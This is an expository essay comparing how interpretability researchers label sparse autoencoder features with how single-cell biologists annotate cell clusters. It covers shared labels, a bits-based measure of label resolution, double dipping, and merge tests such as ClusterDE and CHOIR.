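# What interpretability feature labelling can learn from cell type atlas annotation

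## What a feature label and a cell type label are

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network as it processes an input. One of its main methods breaks the network's internal activity into thousands or millions of components, called features. A language model then writes a short label for each feature, such as "plural nouns" for one that responds to plural nouns. Researchers have published large collections of these labels, in which many different features have the same label.

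Single-cell biologists, who study gene activity in individual cells, face a similar difficulty. They use software to sort cells into groups, then name each group based on which genes are active in it, and several groups often get the same name. They have procedures for deciding which groups to merge and for keeping names stable as new data arrive. Some of these procedures may help people who label features.

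### How biologists name groups of cells

A gene is active in a cell when the cell copies it into RNA. Single-cell RNA sequencing counts those copies in thousands of cells at once and produces a table with a row for each gene and a column for each cell. The running example in *Chapter 5 Clustering*, part of an online manual from the open-source software project Bioconductor, is a table of 33,694 genes and 3,951 human blood cells.

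Such a table is too large to interpret by eye, so software groups the cells. It keeps the genes that vary most and compresses them into a smaller set of coordinates. It then builds a graph that links each cell to its nearest neighbours, the cells with the most similar gene expression, and gives more weight to links between closer cells. Finally, it looks for communities, which are sets of cells with more links among themselves than to the rest. Each community is a cluster.

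The number of clusters depends on how many neighbours the analyst chooses to link each cell to. If each blood cell is linked to its 5 nearest neighbours, the algorithm returns 27 clusters. With 10 neighbours it returns 16, and with 50 it returns 10. Bioconductor compares this setting to the magnification of a microscope and considers questions about the "true" number of clusters usually meaningless.

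At this stage a cluster has only a number. To name it, an annotator looks for marker genes, which Bioconductor's *Chapter 7 Marker gene detection* defines as genes that are much more active in one cluster than in the other cells. If a cell type is already known to express those genes, the annotator can use the cluster as a proxy for that type. *Annotation of cell types (ACT)* reviewed more than 5,200 papers from 2020 to September 2022 and found that about 90% used manual annotation. This work takes a good deal of judgement. According to Bioconductor's *Chapter 7 Cell type annotation*, interpretation is arguably the hardest part of the analysis, and most practitioners have only an "I'll know it when I see it" sense of what a cell type is.

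Even in the blood cell example, when Bioconductor compared the clusters with names from a reference dataset, several clusters shared the label "monocytes" and several others shared "B cells". Conversely, the clustering did not effectively separate CD4+ from CD8+ T cells, which immunologists regard as distinct. Other differences, such as whether a T cell was activated, probably had more influence on the grouping.

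An atlas combines many datasets of this sort under one set of names. The Human Cell Atlas' first official atlas of the human intestine, *Human Gut Cell Atlas (HGCA) v1.0*, contains 944,390 cells from 265 donors and 24 studies. Its contributors met for two international "annotation jamborees" and agreed on a taxonomy with five levels and 94 cell identities. *Single‐Cell and Spatial Omics* reported 62 million cells from around 9,100 donors in the wider Human Cell Atlas, an international project to map every human cell type.

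### How a sparse autoencoder produces features

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Each position in the list is a neuron, and individual neurons are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One likely cause is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

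A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that tries to recover those combinations. It has two parts. The encoder takes an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ and computes how strongly each feature $i$ is active:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big)_i$$

Here $W_e$ is a matrix of learned weights, $\mathbf{b}_d$ and $\mathbf{b}_e$ are learned offsets, and ReLU turns every negative number into zero, so a feature is either off or on with some positive strength. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector as a weighted sum:

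$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of one feature in activation space. Training penalises the SAE for the error in the rebuilt vector and for the total strength of the active features. Because of the second penalty, the SAE learns to rebuild each vector from only a few features out of a large dictionary.

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and they studied one with 4,096 features closely. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives 16,384 to 262,144 features as the typical range today, with fewer than 1% active on any one input. As with the clusters, someone has to choose the number of features, and training doesn't name them. A newly trained feature is a direction plus a rule for when it fires.

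### How features get their labels

A person can name a feature by reading texts on which it fires and working out what they have in common. Nobody can do that for a hundred thousand features, so researchers use language models instead, a practice called automated interpretability. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) presents an openly available pipeline that shows the steps well.

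Paulo and colleagues first ran 10 million tokens of web text through the model and recorded where each feature fired. In one SAE with about 131,000 features per layer, 15% of the features never fired on this sample and 30% fired no more than 200 times, leaving few or no examples to label them from. For each of the others, the pipeline collected 40 excerpts of 32 tokens in which the feature fired, marked the tokens it fired on, and listed the activation strength after each excerpt. The pipeline then gave the excerpts to a second language model, the explainer, and asked it to describe concisely what they had in common. The explainer's answer became the label. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost at $200 per million features.

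The label depends on which excerpts the explainer is given. When the explainer was given only the most strongly activating excerpts, it wrote concise, specific labels that fitted those excerpts well but weaker ones badly. Excerpts from across the whole activation range led to labels that covered more of what the feature did, but some were too broad to mean much. A broader label is presumably also true of more neighbouring features. Researchers often compromise. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, gives the explainer up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the range.

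Researchers then test the label, most often by detection scoring. A judge, usually another language model, sees the label and a text and predicts whether the feature fires anywhere in that text. Paulo and colleagues used 100 texts on which the feature fired and 100 on which it did not, drawing the firing texts evenly from ten bands of activation strength. A judge that guesses at random gets about half right. One feature in their study, labelled "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence", has a detection score of 0.95. Another, whose label begins "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts", scores 0.68.

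In older tests, the judge predicted how strongly the feature would fire on each token, a procedure called simulation. Paulo and colleagues argue that a label should work as a yes-or-no classifier, since a feature is inactive on nearly all text and the main thing to know is when it fires at all. Detection also takes much less compute. Across 81 labels that people had rated, detection scores agreed with the human ratings about as well as simulation scores did, with rank correlations of 0.59 for detection and 0.60 for simulation.

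### Describing and identifying

Suppose a catalogue contains two features. One fires on plural nouns in algebra, such as "polynomials" and "roots", and the other on plural nouns in scientific writing, such as "enzymes". An explainer could correctly label both "plural nouns", but a reader who has only the label could not tell which feature it belongs to.

The example is close to a real case. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined labels that human experts had written for features of two language models and found that 101 features were labelled "plural nouns". The experts' notes mention "algebra contexts" for some of these features and "scientific contexts" for others.

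A label *describes* a unit (a feature or a cluster) if it is true of that unit. It *identifies* the unit if it is true of that unit and no other in the catalogue. "Plural nouns" describes both features above but identifies neither. Researchers compute a detection score for one feature at a time, so a high score is evidence that the label describes the feature.

McCann's formal definition is narrower, since two features collide when their labels are the same string of characters. Such collisions are easy to count, but a uniquely worded label may still not identify its feature. If one feature were labelled "plural nouns" and its neighbour "nouns ending in -s", the labels would differ, but each would be true of most of what activates the other feature.

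Whether a label identifies something also depends on what else the catalogue contains, as biologists know from marker genes. Tan, Puig-Barbe and colleagues (2025), in *The Cell Ontology in the age of single-cell omics*, call a gene a useful marker if its expression picks out a cell type unambiguously *in some context*. Their example is *Lhx1*, which microscopists use to recognise Cajal-Retzius cells, a type of neuron. *Lhx1* is not specific to those cells in an atlas of the whole mouse brain, but it is much more specific among cells from the hippocampus, where most of an adult mouse's surviving Cajal-Retzius cells are found. Similarly, the label "plural nouns" might identify a feature in a catalogue of one small layer but stop doing so once somebody adds a second layer.

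Some biologists count a cluster of cells as a cell type only if they can tell it apart from other clusters. *The evolving definition of plant cell type* quotes this rule from the fruit fly atlas, where a cluster counts as a cell type only if known marker genes can separate it from the others. Automated interpretability has no such condition. A feature is in the catalogue because the SAE learned it, whether or not anyone can say how it differs from its neighbours.

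### Where the comparison holds and where it is loose

The two kinds of labelling line up roughly as follows.

| Single-cell biology | Interpretability | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Cell | Token in its context | A cell is a physical object. A token's activations depend on the text before it and on the layer. |
| Cluster | Feature | A cluster is a set of cells. A feature is a direction, with a strength on each token. |
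| Marker gene | Activating pattern, meaning what the texts that fire the feature have in common | Genes come from a fixed list that the instrument measures. Nobody has a list of possible patterns. |
| Clustering resolution | Dictionary size | The analyst chooses both, but a larger dictionary has to be trained anew. |
| Atlas | Feature catalogue | An atlas pools many donors. A catalogue usually covers the SAEs of one model. |

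The table draws an analogy between clusters and features. A procedure's success on clusters is a reason to try it on features, but it may rely on something that features lack, so each procedure needs its own test. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) likens features to cells as the building blocks of a larger system, but adds that the analogy "shouldn't be taken too literally" because cells are well defined and features are not. That difference is smaller when features are compared with clusters, as in the table, because biologists have no settled definition of a cell type either.

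A clustering algorithm normally puts each cell in exactly one cluster, and annotators treat cell type names at a given level as mutually exclusive. By contrast, many features fire on each token, up to about 60 in the SAEs that Paulo and colleagues studied. This difference affects almost every method. A biologist can compare two clusters as separate sets because they share no cells, but two features may fire on largely the same tokens. To find out how the features differ, a researcher has to look at the tokens on which only one of them fires.

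A feature from an ordinary SAE also belongs to a single layer, because the SAE learns only from that layer's activations. A plural-noun feature in an early layer and another in a late layer are separate units with separate directions, even if the same words activate them. McCann therefore treats a label that spans several layers as certain to cover different units. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, covers newer methods, transcoders and crosscoders, that extract features across several layers. Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, each of which can contribute to the output of several layers. A cell type name applies much more widely than an SAE feature's label, since biologists expect to find the same type in the next donor.

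The dictionary matters as much as the layer. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some could replace features that the smaller SAE already had. Others improved its performance when added, so the smaller dictionary had been missing something. With a second technique, they found that features are not atomic either. These results are evidence against the hope that an SAE yields one complete list of basic features. Cell clusters also change with the analyst's settings, but a biologist can treat a cluster as a stand-in for a cell type that exists apart from the software. It remains open whether a feature likewise corresponds to something that exists apart from the SAE. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether networks are really composed of features, though similar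 features in different models suggested to them that features have some existence beyond a single model.

Biologists have reason for their confidence, because they can often check a cell type against evidence other than gene expression. Tan and colleagues give the example of the lung's alveolar type 2 cell, which is defined by its location, its shape and its function of making surfactant, the fluid that coats the air sacs. Clusters have sometimes passed this kind of check. *The Human Cell Atlas* describes an analysis of 31,000 bipolar cells from the mouse retina in which the clusters recovered all 13 subtypes that anatomists had defined over 25 years. The analysis also found two new subtypes, and each turned out to have a distinct shape and position in the tissue.

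The retina is a favourable case, because its cells follow very regular spatial patterns. In the neocortex and hippocampus, researchers have found it harder to match clusters to anatomy. *Identity crisis* (Yang, Tyagi et al., 2026) cites studies in which neurons that project to different places ended up in the same cluster. Even so, a biologist who doubts a label can check it against the tissue.

Researchers have much less to check feature labels against than they have for cell type labels. Kim and colleagues note that no feature comes with a correct explanation to compare its label with, so they rely instead on agreement among several explainers and several scores. The closest thing to a check on function is an intervention, in which researchers change a feature's activation and observe what the model does. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a sentence about the capital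 of the state containing Dallas. When they suppressed the features they had labelled "Texas" and activated "California" features instead, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. They had fixed the labels before they measured the effect, so the result is evidence that the labels describe the features. But "Texas" named a group of related features that the researchers had assembled by hand, and the experiment changed the whole group at once, so it could not show how one "Texas" feature differed from another.

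## Counting how many units share a label

Anyone who takes over a feature catalogue can begin by counting how often each label occurs, using only the list of features and their labels. The count also sets an upper limit on how many features the labels could identify, because a label shared by 101 features can't distinguish between them, however well it describes each one.

### Label groups and resolution

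McCann groups features by exact label, so a feature with a unique label forms a group of one. McCann calls these groups "collision clusters", but the term "label groups" is less likely to be confused with clusters of cells, which are unrelated.

From the group sizes McCann computes the *descriptive resolution* of the labels, which is how far a label narrows down the feature it belongs to. The unit is the bit, and each bit halves the number of candidates. Picking one feature out of $N$ takes $\log_2 N$ bits. If $n$ features share a label, a reader who knows the label still needs $\log_2 n$ bits to find the right one. Resolution is the first quantity minus the average of the second over all features:

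$$I(F;A)=\log_2 N-\sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

Here $F$ is a feature drawn at random, $A$ is its label, and $n_a$ is the number of features with label $a$. Take an invented catalogue of eight features with four labels:

| Label | Features | Bits still needed | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| plural nouns | 4 | 2 | 4/8 × 2 = 1.00 |
| past-tense verbs | 2 | 1 | 2/8 × 1 = 0.25 |
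| French text | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| closing brackets | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Picking one of eight features takes 3 bits. After reading the label, a reader still needs 1.25 bits on average, so the resolution is 3 − 1.25 = 1.75 bits. The resolution would be 3 bits if all eight labels were different and 0 if they were all the same.

With $k$ different labels, resolution cannot exceed $\log_2 k$ bits, so an auditor can calculate this upper limit from the number of labels alone. In the example, the limit is 2 bits, which the catalogue would reach only if the four groups were the same size.

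Simpler figures such as average group size are also useful, but the average depends on whether it is taken over labels or features. The eight features have four labels, so the average label covers two features. The average feature belongs to a group of 2.75, because half of the features are in the group of four. The second average better reflects what a reader finds when looking up a feature at random.

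### An audit of 722 hand-written labels

McCann applied these measures to labels from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which studied how two language models, Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B, choose between singular and plural verbs. Marks and colleagues looked for the SAE features with the most influence on that choice and labelled them by hand. A label could describe the text that activates a feature, as "plural nouns" does, or the feature's effect on the output, as "promotes plural verbs" does.

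McCann's version of this corpus has 722 features and 235 different labels. Of those labels, 129 occur once. The other 106 cover 593 features, so 82.1% of the features share a label with at least one other feature. The ten most common labels cover 38.9% of the corpus.

Resolution is 6.65 bits out of a possible 9.50. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely features. The label "plural nouns" accounts for 0.93 of those bits, about a third, because so many features share it.

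McCann gives a mean group size of 3.07, averaged over labels. The sizes McCann lists for the fifteen largest groups are enough to show that the average over features is above 20.

The labels reach 61.8% of the maximum resolution for Gemma and 80.9% for Pythia. If the corpus has 470 Gemma features and 277 Pythia features, as McCann states, a label narrows the choice to the equivalent of about ten features in Gemma and three in Pythia. McCann attributes the difference largely to the corpus having more Gemma features from the same conceptual region.

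### How far the 82% figure generalises

Marks and colleagues chose features by their influence on the model's output, not at random. They estimated how much the model's preference for "are" over "is" would change if the model read "The teacher" but a feature had the activation it has on "The teachers". They kept the features whose effect passed a threshold, and did this for four kinds of sentence. In a separate study they looked for features that a classifier used to guess people's professions from biographies, in data where gender matched profession perfectly.

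The labels reflect those tasks. Of the fifteen most common, thirteen concern singular and plural forms, and the other two are "she" and "he". A full catalogue would cover many more subjects, which could lower the proportion of features that share a label. But it would also contain more features about plurals, and adding features can only enlarge the existing groups. The 82.1% is therefore a poor estimate for a full catalogue and could be too high or too low.

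The annotators also had little reason to tell similar features apart. One of their Gemma circuits has 223 nodes, and Marks and colleagues grouped the annotated features by function so that readers could follow the diagram. Repeated labels make this grouping easier. McCann argues that expert labels give a lower bound on label sharing, since automated explainers are given fewer activations and have no incentive to distinguish features. This is plausible, but an explainer that writes a full sentence about each feature may produce fewer repeated labels than an expert sorting features into groups.

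The corpus description also contains a small error. The stated 470 and 277 features, minus one duplicate, add up to 746, not 722. If the missing 24 features belong in the corpus, the share with a common label could be between 79% and 86%, so the main finding would hold.

Layers make more difference, since 60 of the 106 repeated labels occur in more than one layer. A catalogue that includes the layer in each feature's name would already separate many of these features. McCann does not give the number that would still share a name, but we can work out a minimum from the number of sites listed for each common label. A site is one component of one layer, such as the attention output of layer 3. The 101 "plural nouns" features occupy 18 sites. At most 17 of them can be alone at their site, so at least 84 share both label and site with another feature.

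| Label | Features | Sites | Fewest that share label and site |
|---|---|---|---|
| plural nouns | 101 | 18 | 84 |
| plural animate nouns | 36 | 15 | 22 |
| promotes singular verbs | 25 | 6 | 20 |
| singular animate nouns | 18 | 10 | 9 |
| "she" | 10 | 1 | 10 |

Applying the same reasoning to all fifteen common labels gives at least 239 features, a third of the corpus, if McCann counted the two models' sites separately. Adding the site to the name would help, but between 33% and 82% of the features would still share a name.

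Exact matching has the opposite fault, since it treats labels that differ only in wording as distinct. The corpus has 18 features labelled "promotes plural verbs", 14 labelled "predicts plural verbs" and 9 labelled "promotes plural verb forms". If these mean the same thing, they form one group of 41, and resolution falls from 6.65 to about 6.56 bits. But McCann's count also leaves out the annotators' notes. Annotators wrote notes on 70 features, and 39 of those notes contain qualifications such as "mostly" or "except". Printing the notes beside the labels in a catalogue would separate some features that now look the same.

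### Labels from language models

McCann did not measure labels from automated interpretability. Exact matching would probably miss most shared labels in that setting, because language models can express one idea in many ways. An auditor needs to compare meanings instead, usually with a text embedding model, which turns each label into a vector so that labels with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors agree, and equals 1 when the directions are identical.

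He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *SAEExplainer* on 2,000 features from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They ranked all pairs of features by the similarity of their decoder directions and took the least similar tenth. They then measured what share of those pairs had labels in the most similar tenth of all label pairs. If labels had no relation to directions, that share would be 10%.

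| Source of the labels | Distant pairs with very similar labels | Average label similarity of distant pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia default | 15.92% | 0.475 |
| Neuronpedia, with Claude | 6.66% | 0.406 |
| SAEExplainer | 3.74% | 0.383 |

GPT-4o-mini wrote the default labels on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts feature catalogues. Features with very different directions were more likely than random pairs to have similar default labels. One such pair was labelled "Technical terms related to web development and design" and "Technical terms related to databases and software development". SAEExplainer is a model that He and colleagues trained to produce labels from which another model could write texts that activate the feature. It labelled the first feature as HTML and CSS elements and the second as database seeding and migration code.

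The 15.92% is not comparable to McCann's 82.1%, because He and colleagues treat exactly a tenth of all pairs as very similar for every source of labels. Their percentage therefore reflects where the similar labels fall, not how many there are. It also leaves out the features that are closest together, which a reader is most likely to confuse. Two neighbouring features in their study fire on "has" and "have", and SAEExplainer described both as being about possession or existence. He and colleagues count this as a success, since related features should have related labels. But for someone trying to identify a feature, the useful part of those labels is whatever distinguishes the two verbs.

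Features with nearly the same label can behave quite differently. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) took six features and found the ten nearest neighbours of each, once by the meaning of their labels and once by decoder direction. The neighbours by meaning had labels that were close to paraphrases, but they varied widely in nonlocality, the paper's measure of how abstract a feature is. The neighbours by direction had much more similar nonlocality, even when their subjects differed. Six starting features are too few to estimate how often features with similar labels differ this way.

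A full audit for paraphrases among the 16,384 features that Kim and colleagues examined would involve about 134 million pairs, and their system directs people to pairs that already look similar. To audit labels, an auditor could embed every label, have people read a sample of pairs at different levels of similarity, and set a cut-off where the pairs stop meaning the same thing. The auditor could then report how many other labels pass the cut-off for each feature. Counting this way is safer than linking similar labels into groups, because a chain of small changes in wording can join two labels that have little in common. No published audit appears to have applied this procedure to a whole feature catalogue.

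An auditor can also count repetition without using labels. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) propose that a good dictionary should have one unit per concept, and they look for violations among features with nearly identical decoder directions. Across hundreds of SAEs, they found more of this redundancy among the features that contribute most to the total activation. The ten features that fire most often typically supply 7.8% of the activation on an input, even in dictionaries with thousands of features. McCann's formula gives every feature equal weight. Weighting features by their activation would better reflect the redundancy that someone tracing a model's computation encounters, because they see the most active features most often.

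Whatever the measure, the catalogue should list the members of each group. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) used a tool that gives each group of neurons a single title and prints the number that match. For each prompt, the tool returned between 286 and 755 titles, and the group sizes added up to between 2,189 and 7,130 neurons. Readers can see from the sizes that each title covers several neurons, but the tool's export did not list which ones, so the researchers could not check whether groups overlapped or count the distinct neurons behind the titles.

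### How cell atlases came to share names

Biologists arrived at shared names in a similar way, because their methods produced clusters faster than anyone could describe them. *Discovery of optimal cell type classification marker genes* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) traces the growth in the number of clusters identified in the human brain. An early study of one region, the middle temporal gyrus, found 75 cell types in about 16,000 nuclei. A later study of the whole brain found 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters in more than three million nuclei. Experts' lists of marker genes did not keep up. Liu and colleagues note that these lists sometimes give a specific cell type the same markers as its broader parent type, which cannot distinguish it from the parent's other subtypes.

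When a cluster matches no known type, researchers often give it a general name and a number. Miller, Gouwens and colleagues (2020), in *Common Cell type Nomenclature for the mammalian brain*, cite "interneuron 1" and "Ex1" as examples, which the original papers link to a figure, a table or a passage of text. Miller and colleagues consider this reasonable within one project but say it makes comparing studies daunting. Each study numbers its interneurons independently of the others.

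A count of exact matches also misses shared labels that differ only by a number. In the invented catalogue above, renaming the four "plural nouns" features "plural nouns 1" to "plural nouns 4" would raise the resolution from 1.75 to 2.75 bits without adding any information about what the features do. An auditor who wants to measure the descriptions should remove such numbers before counting, so that "interneuron 1" and "interneuron 2" become two clusters with the shared label "interneuron".

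Names based on marker genes can fail even when every name is different. A user on a forum of the Allen Institute, a brain research organisation, complains in the thread *Single cell cluster naming* that some papers name a cluster after a gene that another cluster expresses more strongly. The post is anecdotal, but the institute's scientists agree in their reply that many cell types share markers. Their recommendations include using neutral labels such as "X high/Y low" rather than assigning a cell type name prematurely.

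Large atlases manage the problem by naming cells at several levels. *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (2023) divides the adult mouse brain into 34 classes, 338 subclasses, 1,201 supertypes and 5,322 clusters. The Human Cell Atlas' *Human Brain Cell Atlas v1.0* has 30 superclusters, 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters, although the Allen Institute's *Human brain taxonomy of cell types* counts 31 superclusters in the same data. Under McCann's ceiling, a name at each level could contribute at most $\log_2 k$ bits towards finding one of the smallest units.

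| Level of the name | Names | Smallest units | Average units per name | Highest possible resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse class | 34 | 5,322 clusters | 157 | 41% |
| Mouse subclass | 338 | 5,322 clusters | 16 | 68% |
| Mouse supertype | 1,201 | 5,322 clusters | 4.4 | 83% |
| Human supercluster | 30 | 3,313 subclusters | 110 | 42% |
| Human cluster | 461 | 3,313 subclusters | 7.2 | 76% |

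These percentages are similar to the 70% that McCann found for feature labels. But a reader of the mouse atlas knows that a subclass contains several clusters and can look up which ones, whereas a reader who sees the label "plural nouns" can't tell that 101 features share it.

Sharing increases again when biologists replace their own names with terms from the Cell Ontology, a standard vocabulary of cell types. Tan and colleagues explain that its terms represent canonical cell types, the normal types found in healthy tissue, so several clusters can fall under one term. *LLM-based cell type annotation harmonization across single-cell studies using GCTHarmony* reports 3,076 terms in the January 2025 version, fewer than the 3,313 subclusters in the human brain atlas alone. If annotators gave each subcluster one term, at least 238 subclusters would have to share a term with another, even if the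 annotators used every term in the ontology, including those for blood and muscle. If they used only the 424 terms that the same paper lists as commonly used, at least 2,890 subclusters would have to share.

The real numbers would be higher than these minimums. If an atlas publishes both an author-chosen name and an ontology term for each cluster, an auditor could calculate the exact figure by grouping the clusters by term and applying McCann's formula to the group sizes.

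Some of this sharing is appropriate. *Human Brain Cell Atlas v1.0 Taxonomy (Neurons)* (Siletti) describes subclusters made by running a clustering algorithm again within each cluster. Some subclusters are distinct, while others are temporary states of the same cells or parts of a continuous gradient. Two subclusters that are states of the same cells or parts of the same gradient may deserve the same cell type name, but a count of shared labels does not distinguish them from two distinct types that an annotator failed to tell apart.

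## Deciding whether units with the same label should be merged

The count of shared labels alone can't distinguish between two explanations for the 101 features labelled "plural nouns". The features might all do different things, in which case each needs a better label. Or the SAE might have divided a smaller number of features too finely, in which case grouping some of them would make the catalogue clearer.

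Merging units also makes a catalogue look better, whether or not the units belong together. In the invented catalogue of eight features, merging the four "plural nouns" features would leave five units and raise the labels from 58% to 83% of their maximum resolution. A decision to merge should therefore rest on evidence other than the units' labels.

### Why clustering algorithms split uniform populations

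Over-clustering means dividing cells into more clusters than real differences support, and under-clustering means putting cells of different types in one cluster.

Over-clustering is common because most clustering algorithms return groups whether or not real groups exist. Even cells of a single type differ in their measured gene expression, partly because the measurement is noisy. By chance, some sets of these cells have more nearest-neighbour links among themselves, and the algorithm returns those sets as clusters. In *A knockoff calibration method to avoid over-clustering in single-cell RNA-sequencing*, DenAdel, Ramseier and colleagues (2025) simulated cells of one type and clustered them with the default settings of Seurat, a widely used analysis package. Seurat returned four clusters. When they simulated three types, it again returned four, because it split the largest type in two.

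An analyst can get fewer clusters by lowering the resolution, but that setting applies to the whole dataset. Balderson, Piper and colleagues (2023), in *Cytocipher determines significantly different populations of cells in single-cell RNA-seq data*, clustered about 3,000 human blood cells at a series of resolutions. Some subtypes of CD8+ T cells appeared only at a resolution that over-clustered other cell types. Several methods, including theirs, therefore over-cluster the data on purpose and then test which clusters to merge.

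### Double dipping

When an algorithm clusters cells by gene expression, some genes are bound to differ between two clusters in that same data. The obvious test, which merges two clusters if no gene differs between them, is therefore unreliable when it reuses the data, a mistake statisticians call double dipping.

Suppose a researcher measures 100 adults whose heights have a standard deviation of 7 cm, then splits them into the tallest 50 and the shortest 50. The average heights will differ by about 11 cm, and the difference will be highly significant on a standard test, even though all 100 people came from one population. The groups will also differ in weight and shoe size, which tend to increase with height. Similarly, splitting cells into groups based on a few genes produces differences in every gene correlated with them.

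The effect on real analyses is large. Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic control removes spurious discoveries from double dipping*, simulated a single type of T cell 200 times, had Seurat divide the cells into two clusters, and tested for genes that differed between them. Seurat reported false marker genes in every run, with all five statistical tests they tried. In an earlier version of the work, *ClusterDE*, Song, Li and colleagues (2023) used real cells from five pure cell lines, each of which should form one cluster. Standard methods found thousands of differing genes within these lines, in many cases more than half of all genes.

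Holding back some of the cells for the test does not solve the problem. If the researcher measured another 100 people and divided them at the same height, the new groups would differ just as much. A method called Countsplit instead divides the measurements within each cell. For example, it might split a gene's count of 10 into 6 in one table and 4 in another. It then clusters the cells using the first table and tests for differences using the second. This works if genes vary independently. Real genes are correlated, and on simulated data with realistic correlations, Song and colleagues found that Countsplit still produced far more false markers than its 5% target allowed.

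### Negative controls

Song and colleagues' own method, ClusterDE, doesn't try to avoid double dipping. It measures how much difference double dipping produces by itself, and subtracts it. Given two clusters that an analyst is unsure about, it works as follows:

1. It simulates a second dataset with the same genes and the same number of cells, but only one cell type. The simulated genes have the same averages, variances and correlations as the real ones.
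2. It runs the analyst's usual clustering method on both datasets and divides each into two clusters.
3. It scores how strongly each gene differs between the two clusters, once in the real data and once in the simulated data.
4. It subtracts the simulated score from the real score and keeps only the genes for which the remainder is large enough.

If no genes are left, the analyst has a reason to merge the clusters. Song and colleagues ran ClusterDE on the five pure cell lines with each of five statistical tests. It found no marker genes in 22 of the 25 combinations, and with its default test it found none in any line. Its performance depends on the test, however. In the simulations of a single T cell type, two of the five tests gave false discovery rates of 16% and 28%, against a target of 5%.

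The negative control also has to be realistic. Song and colleagues tried making one by shuffling each gene's values among the cells, which is simpler than simulating a new dataset. Shuffling removed the correlations between genes, and the method then controlled false discoveries less reliably.

DenAdel and colleagues put the negative control inside the real dataset. For each real gene, their program, callback, adds a fake one (a "knockoff") with a similar distribution but no connection to any cell type. It then clusters the cells using the real and fake genes together. If the real genes differ between two clusters no more convincingly than the fake ones do, callback counts this as over-clustering and clusters the cells again with fewer groups.

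Another method, sc-SHC, starts with all cells in one group and tests each proposed division before accepting it. This protects against over-clustering, but if the method wrongly rejects an early division, it never tests the finer divisions below it. In DenAdel and colleagues' comparison on 20 mouse tissues, sc-SHC returned a single group for some of them, including the pancreas.

### CHOIR

CHOIR (clustering hierarchy optimization by iterative random forests) instead deliberately divides the cells too finely, then merges the resulting clusters from the bottom up. *CHOIR improves significance-based detection of cell types and states from single-cell data* (2025), published in *Nature Genetics*, compares it with 15 other clustering methods on 230 simulated and five real datasets. The method and detailed results described here come from a preprint of the same title by Sant, Mucke and Corces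 (2024), which covers 14 other methods, 100 simulated datasets and four real ones.

CHOIR first builds a tree of clusters. It starts with all cells in one cluster, then reclusters them at increasingly high resolutions to divide them into smaller clusters. Once it has found the major groups, it selects a new set of highly variable genes within each group, because the genes that best separate neurons from blood cells may not help to separate two kinds of neuron. It stops dividing a group when the two neighbouring clusters that are farthest apart fail the merge test. By then most of the clusters are probably too small.

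CHOIR then works up from the bottom of the tree, comparing clusters that came from the same larger cluster. It takes an equal number of cells from each and uses half of them to train a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. The classifier learns to predict a cell's cluster from its gene expression, and CHOIR measures its accuracy on the other half of the cells. It also shuffles the cluster labels among the cells and trains another classifier on them. By default, it repeats the whole comparison 100 times on different samples of the cells.

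CHOIR merges two clusters if a classifier trained on their real labels does not predict significantly better than classifiers trained on shuffled labels. Suppose the classifiers trained on shuffled labels are right between 44% and 56% of the time. CHOIR would merge a pair of clusters that the classifier can tell apart with 54% accuracy, but keep a pair with 91% accuracy separate. The default significance threshold is 0.05, which CHOIR makes stricter to correct for multiple comparisons. It repeats the test up the tree until it can distinguish all the remaining clusters.

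CHOIR works upwards, so it compares the most similar clusters first. It also records how accurately it could separate each pair and which genes were most useful, so the same test provides candidate marker genes.

Shuffled labels show how well a classifier would do on two random groups, but a clustering algorithm divides a uniform population according to gene expression. A classifier that sees gene expression might therefore learn where the division is, which is double dipping again. tomsing1's blog post *CHOIR*, on using the software, mentions that CHOIR can reduce this risk by splitting counts, but this is optional. How much this matters in practice depends on how CHOIR performs on populations that really are uniform, and on whether data it did not use support its clusters.

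### How well CHOIR performs

Sant and colleagues tested CHOIR on 25 simulated datasets that each contained one population. Only CHOIR, sc-SHC and SC3 consistently returned a single cluster. Five of the 14 competing methods could never do so, because they assume at least two clusters. On more complex simulated data, sc-SHC and SC3 sometimes merged different populations, while CHOIR didn't.

This is good evidence that CHOIR doesn't always learn an arbitrary cut. But the simulator, Splatter, generally does not reproduce the correlations between real genes, and Song and colleagues found that these correlations caused Countsplit to fail. A test on single populations with realistic correlations would be more convincing.

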